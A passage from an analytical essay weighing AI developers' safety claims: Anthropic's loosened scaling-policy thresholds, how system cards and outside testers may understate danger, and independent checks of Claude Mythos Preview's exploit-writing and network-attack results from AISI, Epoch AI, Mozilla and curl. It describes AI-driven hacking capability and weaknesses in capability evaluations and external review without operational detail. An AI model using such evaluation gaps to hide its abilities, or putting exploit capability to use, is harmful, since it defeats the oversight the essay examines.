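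This pressure makes reassurance less informative. If Larch were honest and reported no danger, an outsider's estimate of the danger should fall from 30% to about 5%. If Larch would deny a real danger 60% of the time, the same report should lower the estimate only to 22%.

Understatement can also be unintentional. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought this was unlikely to have made much difference. Still, any such error favoured the result least burdensome to the company.

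Together, the two incentives encourage companies to report that a new model is far more capable than the last one but still just below the danger threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in test scores and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. An honest company with such a model would report the same thing, so nobody can detect the bias from one system card. If developers published numerical thresholds and scores for many models, outsiders could check whether an unusual number of results fell just below the threshold.

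### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. By July 2026, the strictest safeguards had become recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warned that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

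| Date | What Anthropic changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reaching a certain ability to copy itself and operate independently now led to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards. The maximum interval between full evaluations rose from three months to six. | Looser |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. | Looser |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job, keeping one for models that greatly speed up AI progress. It promised regular public risk reports. | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
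| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic specified that AI progress itself must double in speed, not just researchers' productivity. | Narrower |
| 26 May 2026 | The threshold for new biological or chemical weapons changed from "significantly" helping expert-backed teams to replacing scarce world-leading specialists. It now covered disasters on the scale of COVID-19, not only far worse ones. | Mixed |
| 8 July 2026 | AI that greatly speeds up research no longer counts if overall progress is steady or slowing. | Narrower |

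Several of these changes came as models approached the thresholds. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold based on that ability, and on the same day it gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. In April it acknowledged that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met the threshold for new weapons, and said that it would probably revise the wording. It did so seven weeks later.

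The timing fits the incentive to understate, but it also fits an innocent explanation. Faults in a threshold's wording tend to show up only when a model gets close to the threshold. If many earlier models also met the literal wording, the threshold did not identify the unusual danger Anthropic had in mind. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the February rewrite for about a year, so Mythos Preview probably did not cause it.

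In May 2025, Anthropic added filters and tighter security because it could no longer make a strong case that its models posed little biological risk, although it could not show that the risk was high either. In explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that it had been able to afford these safeguards, but that those required at higher levels might be impossible for a single company. It followed the policy when it could afford to and rewrote it before the requirements became too expensive. This shows how little a voluntary threshold can bind a company when obeying it is very expensive, though it does not show that Anthropic misreported any test.

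Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers in the lead. The old policy also let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund accept much of this defence. They disliked the new policy at first but came to think that an honest policy was better than promises the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. Six weeks later, the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's hacking ability.

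The rewrite should reduce the pressure to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, because crossing one no longer implies a pause. Some pressure remains, and Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report only if the report covers a model that passes the AI research threshold and omits information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic's officials and board make these judgements. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also declare a report heavily redacted, and since April it has been able to request a review.

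### Similar changes elsewhere

The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, including safety researchers such as Stuart Russell, found the same trend at three other companies. They reported that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect abandoned earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it has a stake in these judgements. But the reviewers' findings are evidence against the idea that people who fear catastrophe simply accept what AI companies tell them.

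One reviewer also complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose the risks to test. AI ethics researchers make much the same objection.

### The comparison with nuclear safety

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argued that AI companies were replacing established safety standards with weaker ones of their own. Their main subject was military AI, but they also criticised the companies' general frameworks. They compared these with the methods of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate a technology's risk and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

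Engineers can turn a limit like this into a requirement for a particular safety device. The device's maximum allowed probability of failing when needed is one divided by the factor by which it must reduce the risk. If an accident would happen every year without the device, and society will tolerate one every 5,000 years, the device may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02% of the time. That is level 3 on a standard four-level scale, on which level 1 allows failure rates of up to 10% and level 4 allows no more than 0.01%.

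AI frameworks rarely contain numbers of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West object to promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the term or stated an acceptable probability. They also accuse companies of borrowing engineering terms and changing their meaning. A safety case is traditionally a documented argument that a system meets an existing target in a specific setting, but Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to help set the target. They argue that fears of an arms race and "speculative" existential risks have helped companies justify lower standards and take over decisions that belong to the public.

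Their argument is most convincing on who should decide how much risk is acceptable, because a company that builds and tests a model and then makes that decision is setting a limit on its own business. The comparison is weaker on measurement. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and past failures are a reasonable guide to future ones. But an attacker who finds one weakness in a model's filter can use it repeatedly, so a filter that stops 99.98% of ordinary dangerous requests might stop none of that attacker's. Developers could still publish their best estimates of the annual risk, as the forecasters in the Active Site study did for outbreaks, and let others challenge the assumptions.

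No developer appears to have replied directly to the paper, though Anthropic's later documents respond to parts of it. Anthropic reports that capability levels set in advance proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that current evaluations often cannot establish whether a model has crossed one. This is a fair reply to the demand for exact capability thresholds, but not to the demand that someone state how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic now largely agrees with its critics about who should decide, writing that independent third parties should ideally determine which companies' safety arguments are adequate. The two sides remain furthest apart on competition. Anthropic treats its rivals' behaviour as a reason not to bind itself, which is close to the arms-race reasoning that Khlaaf and Myers West reject.

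### What system cards disclose and omit

The Mythos Preview card is more informative than the comparison to advertising suggests. Anthropic tests several versions of the model, including one without the usual safeguards, and reports the highest score, which reduces the risk of understating the model's abilities. It also measures uplift in biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2023, so small increases from one model to the next accumulate in the results.

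The card is less informative about how likely Anthropic's conclusions are to be wrong. Anthropic calls the remaining risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Mythos Preview did so well on the objective tests that Anthropic had to rely more on trends and staff opinions, and it admits that staff reports are subjective and may be unreliable. Late in testing, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. A developer could estimate its error rate by counting how often users got a released model to do something that testers had concluded it could not do.

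Anthropic also says it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the required safeguards are already in place. Less detail makes sense for its own release decision, but other people need to know what the model can do because another company may soon release a similar one without those safeguards.

Outside testers provide only a partial check. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several groups, including government bodies, and used their findings in its own assessment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) judged external reviews "far from independent". The institute's 2026 reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, but a paid tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client. Other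 companies disclose little about whether testers can publish freely.

Testing can also come late. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour internal review, and its staff then used the model for six weeks before the system card appeared.

In most cases, company executives make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of its executives. Anthropic states that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the same executives could have chosen not to.

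### Which way each document is likely to lean

The same company can exaggerate in one document and understate in another, because the documents have different readers and consequences.

| Document | Likelier bias | What would help to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | Exaggerating ability | Results under less favourable conditions, and a list of every test the company ran |
| System card, on general ability | Exaggerating ability | Continued reporting of tests on which new models do worse |
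| System card, on thresholds | Understating danger | The effort spent on elicitation, scores from each stage of testing, and disagreements among staff |
| Safety framework | Loosening a threshold as models approach it | Results for current and unreleased models under the old and new wording |
| Risk report | Understating danger through vague wording or redaction | Numerical estimates, and a published review by someone who has read the full version |
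| External test report | Understating danger to keep the client | Payment terms, time and access allowed, and the right to publish without approval |

Redaction is especially hard for outsiders to check. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The change also means fewer people can notice if a public report omits something important.

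## Claims about hacking ability checked by outsiders

Readers of a system card usually have to take the company's word for what a model can do. Claims about hacking are easier to check, because a program's maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real. In April 2026 Anthropic made striking claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. Several critics called the announcement marketing. Software developers, a government institute and independent researchers have since tested much of what the company claimed.

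### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Attackers need both, and a model may be much better at one than the other. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had reportedly found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

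Anthropic researchers gave more detail the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They repeated an experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.6. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to work overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

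Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to help them fix flaws before other developers released similar models. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that exploit development was a primary reason for the restriction. Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn a flaw into a complete attack.

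### What critics said was missing

Within a week, Heidy Khlaaf told *The Observer* that Anthropic had offered no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false positive rate (how often the model reports flaws that are not real). As the AI Now Institute records, she also argued that the restricted release stopped independent experts from checking the claims, and in June she called the announcement "a marketing post". Emily Bender criticized AI companies more broadly, calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

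People outside AI ethics were bothered by the same gap. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, compares Anthropic's examples to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that human contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Schneier and Lie replied that this left out how often the model raised false alarms. Other models that catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing but nonexistent flaws in correct code, so skilled people still have to sort through their output. Schneier and Lie also said that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. But they thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and they mainly wanted independent audits and published totals.

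Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. It published digital fingerprints of its findings so that people could later confirm it had them in April, which was a sensible way to back up individual findings. But it should also have published its false positive rate, which would not have helped an attacker.

### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview despite the restrictions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions of this test before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

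The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

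These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders or the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the first simulation, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap this large in Mythos Preview's favour about 18% of the time even if the two models were equally good. The later tests had no active defenders either, so the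 higher success rate is no evidence about defended networks. AISI says it is now building simulations with active defenders.

### Seven months ahead of trend

On 11 June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. It combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, seven months is about one and a half doublings, although Epoch AI's index does not measure task length.

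The review also explains why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks so close to saturation that a better model could hardly score higher.

Epoch AI's result is a little less independent of Anthropic than it looks, because much of the jump comes from four sets of tests, most of which involved the company. AISI built one and Anthropic built another. Anthropic also supported the development of the other two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, according to its *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026. That support doesn't make the tests unfair, and AISI's simulations also support Epoch AI's result, but someone who distrusts Anthropic has reason to want the index recalculated without these tests.

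It is harder to establish whether Mythos Preview is much better at *finding* flaws. Models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but these organisations were also searching much harder, some with Anthropic's credits. If a company spends ten times as much and finds five times as many flaws, it has not shown that its new tool is better. Epoch AI therefore left open how much the model had improved at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

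Aisle's replication does not settle this. Epoch AI describes Aisle's result as small models *recognising* several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than locating it in a large program. Aisle also sells security tools, so it benefits if people believe Mythos Preview is nothing special.

### 271 flaws in Firefox

In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and said there were almost no false positives. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla confirmed only 22 as security flaws, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

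Some people doubted that the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities were serious. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that Mozilla's official notice had only 41 entries, three of which credited Anthropic's team. Mozilla replied in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that it puts many internally discovered flaws under one entry, and that it rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. By those ratings, most were not trivial, but Mozilla rates a flaw as high when it produces certain kinds of crash, and generally doesn't build an exploit to find out whether an attacker could use it. An attacker would also usually have to combine several such flaws to take over the browser.

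Mozilla had changed its method as well as the model, so the increase from 22 flaws to 271 does not measure the model's improvement alone. Its engineers had built a system that ran many copies of a model at once, each looking at a different part of the code. Each copy had to write a test that triggered the suspected flaw, which eliminated most false reports. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which only read the code, had produced too many false positives to be practical. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better system.

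Mozilla's figures for April also allow a rough comparison with other tools. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that month, 41 of them reported by outsiders. Besides the 271 flaws credited to Mythos Preview, Mozilla's own staff found 111, split roughly equally among Mythos Preview, other AI models in the same system, and older techniques such as fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs). So Mythos Preview accounted for about 300 flaws, and other models and older techniques for fewer than 40 each. But Mozilla did not report how much it spent on each method, and fuzzers had been running on Firefox for years, so they had already found the flaws they were best at finding.

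### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that has an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its model Mythos Preview, and Stenberg accepted. After weeks of delay, someone who already had access ran the model on curl for him and sent him the report in May.

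The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reports that Stenberg's team spent some hours on them and confirmed one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found flaws better than the AI tools he already used. He added that one program was a small sample and that the model might do better elsewhere.

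### Why the two results are compatible

On Firefox nearly every report was right, and on curl four of the five claimed vulnerabilities were not vulnerabilities. The difference does not have to come from the model. Precision, the share of a tool's reports that are correct, depends partly on how many flaws there are to find:

precision = hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the share of code sections that contain a flaw, *h* is the chance that the tool reports a flaw that is there, and *f* is the chance that it reports one in a sound section.

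Suppose a tool catches half of all flaws and raises a false alarm on one sound section in 1,000. It searches two programs of 10,000 sections each. The first program has barely been searched with AI and contains 200 flaws. The tool reports 100 of them and about ten false alarms, so its precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws, is 91%. Other AI tools have already searched the second program and left five flaws. The tool finds two or three of them and again raises about ten false alarms, so its precision is 20%, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same for both programs.

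Firefox had been through one large search with an earlier Claude model. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, curl's maintainers had used at least three AI security tools, which led to 200 to 300 fixes, including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Lower precision on curl was therefore predictable. Five reports are also too few to estimate precision reliably. If one of the five is correct, the true rate could be from about 1% to 72%.

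But curl still had many flaws. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Daniel's week* of 26 June that the next release, that month, fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. Aisle had found six of them, including one more than 25 years old. Half of all known curl vulnerabilities had gone unnoticed for over six years, so most of the 18 were probably already there when Mythos Preview scanned the code. Earlier searches seem to have removed the flaws that AI tools find most easily and left others that took a different tool or more effort to find. In the formula, that lowers *h* instead of *p*, with the same effect on precision. It also makes a single scan, run by somebody else, weak evidence of the most that Mythos Preview could have found.

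Mozilla's system tested each suspected flaw by running the program, which works well for errors that cause a crash. A crash test can't resolve the false positives on curl, which were about whether documented behaviour counted as a vulnerability. The two projects also apply different standards. Mozilla assumes that certain crashes are dangerous until someone shows otherwise, while curl's maintainers ask whether a flaw would hurt anyone in practice.

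### How often the reports are wrong

Anthropic has since published much of what Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie asked for. By 22 May reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source software. They found that 90.6% were real but downgraded nearly a third of those, so only 62.4% of the total were confirmed as high or critical. Schneier and Lie were right to be wary of the April sample of 198 reports, in which contractors had disagreed with the model's severity rating only 11% of the time.

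Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that outside firms had checked 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November and found 94.2% of those checked to be real. The total covers all Claude models, so it can't be used to work out a rate for Mythos Preview alone. The firms work for Anthropic, and they check the most serious reports first, so a smaller share of the remaining reports could be real. In September, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that 21,119 possible flaws had not been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic as of May. By November, the outside firms had about 31,600 left to check.

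Schneier and Lie asked for the rate in the model's unfiltered output, which Anthropic has still not published. Carlini and colleagues describe a method in which a second copy of Mythos Preview screens each report and discards unconvincing or trivial ones before a person reviews the rest. But the filtered rate is probably a better indication of how much skilled work the model saves, because an attacker with the model could run the same filter.

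A bigger difficulty is that "real" can mean either that a problem exists or that the program's own maintainers accept it as a security flaw. Three sets of results allow a comparison of the two.

| Search | Reports | Real problems | Accepted as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 112 | 112 (100%) | 22 (20%) |
| curl, Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
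| curl, Anthropic's scanning service, November 2026 | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

The last row comes from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Anthropic has not named the model behind OSS-Scanner. The service's 45 reports were mostly accurate, but 36 described ordinary bugs, and Stenberg thought it labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. His team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few reports qualified. On Firefox, Carlini and colleagues counted all 112 of the earlier reports as true positives, although Mozilla confirmed only 22 as security flaws.

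Anthropic's dashboard figure is closer to the "real problems" column than to the last one because it includes flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those an attacker could not normally reach. A company can report a false positive rate of 6% while maintainers conclude that most of its reports don't describe security flaws, and both can be right. Critics who ask for a false positive rate should also ask who decides what counts as a false positive.

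### The human work behind each report

Mythos Preview finds flaws with little human help, but people still have to confirm and fix them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's fixes. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched. It said in April that contractors would check every report before it went out, but by November it had sent maintainers 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request.

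By May, curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day, double the rate of 2025. Its maintainers refused all such reports in July so that they could rest. Stenberg writes that false AI reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, and that a large number of accurate ones is harder to deal with. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced another 22, including the first of high severity since 2023. By late November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. All of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI, but the reporters used many different models and tools. curl's year is therefore good evidence that AI has become very useful for finding flaws, but not that Mythos Preview was uniquely good at it.

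### Claims and criticisms, one by one

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws | Confirmed | AISI's simulations and Epoch AI's index agree, though the simulated networks had no defenders |
| Anthropic: it is also far better at finding flaws | Unresolved | Nobody has published a comparison on the same code with the same budget |
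| Anthropic: it found thousands of serious flaws | Confirmed | Reviewers confirmed 1,094 by May; if the other 4,450 held up only half as often, the total would be about 2,500 |
| Anthropic: some are in every major operating system and browser | Unresolved | The public dashboard covers only open-source software, which excludes Windows |
| Anthropic: it surpasses all but the most skilled people | Unresolved | Mozilla compared it to elite researchers, but nobody has published a direct contest |
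| Anthropic: people without security training can get working exploits from it | Unresolved | The evidence is a few stories about Anthropic's own engineers |
| Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie: Anthropic gave no false positive rate | Confirmed | Anthropic later published a rate, for filtered reports only |
| Khlaaf: it gave no comparison with existing security tools | Confirmed | It gave examples of flaws those tools had missed, but no rates or costs |
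| Khlaaf: restricted access kept independent experts from checking | Partly confirmed | AISI could test the model, but most researchers could not |
| Stenberg: it finds flaws no better than earlier AI tools | Unresolved | This fits the curl scan, but one scan is too little evidence |
| Khlaaf and Stenberg: the announcement was mainly marketing | Refuted as a claim that the abilities were invented | Anthropic may still have wanted the publicity |

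The claim about people without training matters for dangerous capability evaluations because it is a claim about uplift. Engineers at an AI company can write software and get good work out of a model, so they are poor stand-ins for novices. Testing the claim would take a controlled trial like the ones in biology. A hacking trial should be cheaper, since participants need only a computer and a practice network.

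Whether Anthropic needed to restrict the model is also unresolved. Epoch AI thinks that wide access to such a model would force everyone to patch software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. Sceptics reply that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence because GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and serious attacks can take months to prepare or discover. The restriction made most sense for exploit development, where Mythos Preview had a clear lead, and did less to stop attackers from finding flaws because other AI tools were already good at that.

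Schneier and Lie also objected to a private company deciding whose software gets protected first. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, but the company still decides who qualifies.

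## Whether concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Outside testers confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. An AI ethics researcher can accept their results and still object to the whole effort, because the experts, money and headlines that went to Mythos Preview did not go to people whom AI systems already harm. *Nature*'s editors made this attention displacement claim in a 2023 editorial, quoted in the philosophical reply *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

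The claim combines four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| What catastrophic risk might displace | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after reading about catastrophe |
| Press coverage | Editors run fewer stories about present harms than they otherwise would |
| Research money and staff | Funders and employers move grants and jobs from one field to the other |
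| Law | Lawmakers or regulators drop a protection to make room for rules about catastrophe |

### A fixed budget and a poor use of it

Concern about catastrophe can displace concern about present harms only if both draw on a limited supply. Suppose a total *T* of something, such as grant money, divides into *C* for catastrophic AI risk, *P* for present AI harms and *O* for everything else. The change in *P* is then

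ΔP = ΔT − ΔC − ΔO.

Attention to catastrophic risks can grow without reducing attention to present harms if total attention grows enough or if the increase is drawn from other topics. For example, a donor who switches from malaria nets to AI safety takes no money from research on hiring discrimination.

The share of AI coverage about present harms can fall even as the number of stories about them rises. A newspaper might run 100 stories a month about AI, 20 of them about present harms and five about catastrophe. A year later it might run 300 a month, with 45 about present harms and 60 about catastrophe. The share about present harms would have fallen from 20% to 15%, but the number would have more than doubled. To argue that concern about catastrophe displaced coverage of present harms, a critic would have to show that the newspaper would otherwise have run more than 45 stories about them.

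The argument also holds only if the new use of the money is worse than the old one. If moving a grant from one field to the other prevents more harm, the first field loses money, but the move is not a distraction. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about the size of the risks, because whether people see spending on catastrophic risk as wasted or overdue depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

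Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the fullest philosophical analysis of the argument that talk of existential risk draws attention from present harms. As they reconstruct it, such talk has four effects: it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from those harms.

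Swoboda and colleagues find the argument that concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms largely unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the almost eightfold growth in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did so while playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues accept some trade-offs, however. Someone worried about discrimination might spend a safety budget on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI might consider useless.

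Their criticism works against the argument as they reconstruct it, but a simpler version doesn't depend on any of the four effects. If a regulator with 30 staff must write rules on biological weapons, it has fewer hours left for rules on discrimination, whatever executives say or investors do. Risto Uuk, one of the team, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. His affiliation is no reason to reject the analysis. However, its evidence about law comes mostly from the United States, and the European case below fits it less well.

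### How headlines about extinction affect public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent across topics, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

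Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of present harms.

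| Rating of present harms | Study | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
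| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if anything, people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

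The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third study did not reproduce it, but the two estimates are 0.53 points apart, and judging from the reported P values, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Either of two differences in design might have affected the results. In the second study, half the participants were British and each person rated one statement of each kind, while in the third everyone was American and rated all of them. It therefore remains slightly uncertain whether such headlines make present harms seem less important. Any effect is probably small, since the third study's results on its ten-point scales are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

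The experiments therefore give good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. They are less informative about what happens when stories about extinction replace stories about bias, because the control group read nothing. Participants could also rate every risk a nine, so the ratings did not force them to choose between risks. The first two studies also asked for a ranking, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's main analysis covers only the ratings. The experiments also measured responses soon after participants read five headlines, not after months of news.

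A survey cannot show how a foundation divides its grants or what a minister cuts. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Press coverage, money and staff

The evidence on press coverage is much thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often uses existential themes. That shows such stories exist, but not that they replaced stories about present harms. To test that, researchers would need to count both kinds of story over several years, along with all other AI coverage.

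Swoboda and colleagues' discussion of money relies on Grunewald's 2023 review of indirect evidence, written a few months after the pause letter. Grunewald found that Google searches for AI ethics topics had mostly held steady or grown, that critics of AI companies were gaining followers on Twitter, and that foundations were still funding AI ethics groups. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023, more than twice its previous grant. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme risks.

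This was reasonable evidence against an immediate collapse in support for work on present harms. But ChatGPT had raised interest in almost every AI topic, so AI ethics might have grown even more without the talk of extinction. Grants can also take a long time to reflect a change in priorities. The review is now mainly of historical interest, partly because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

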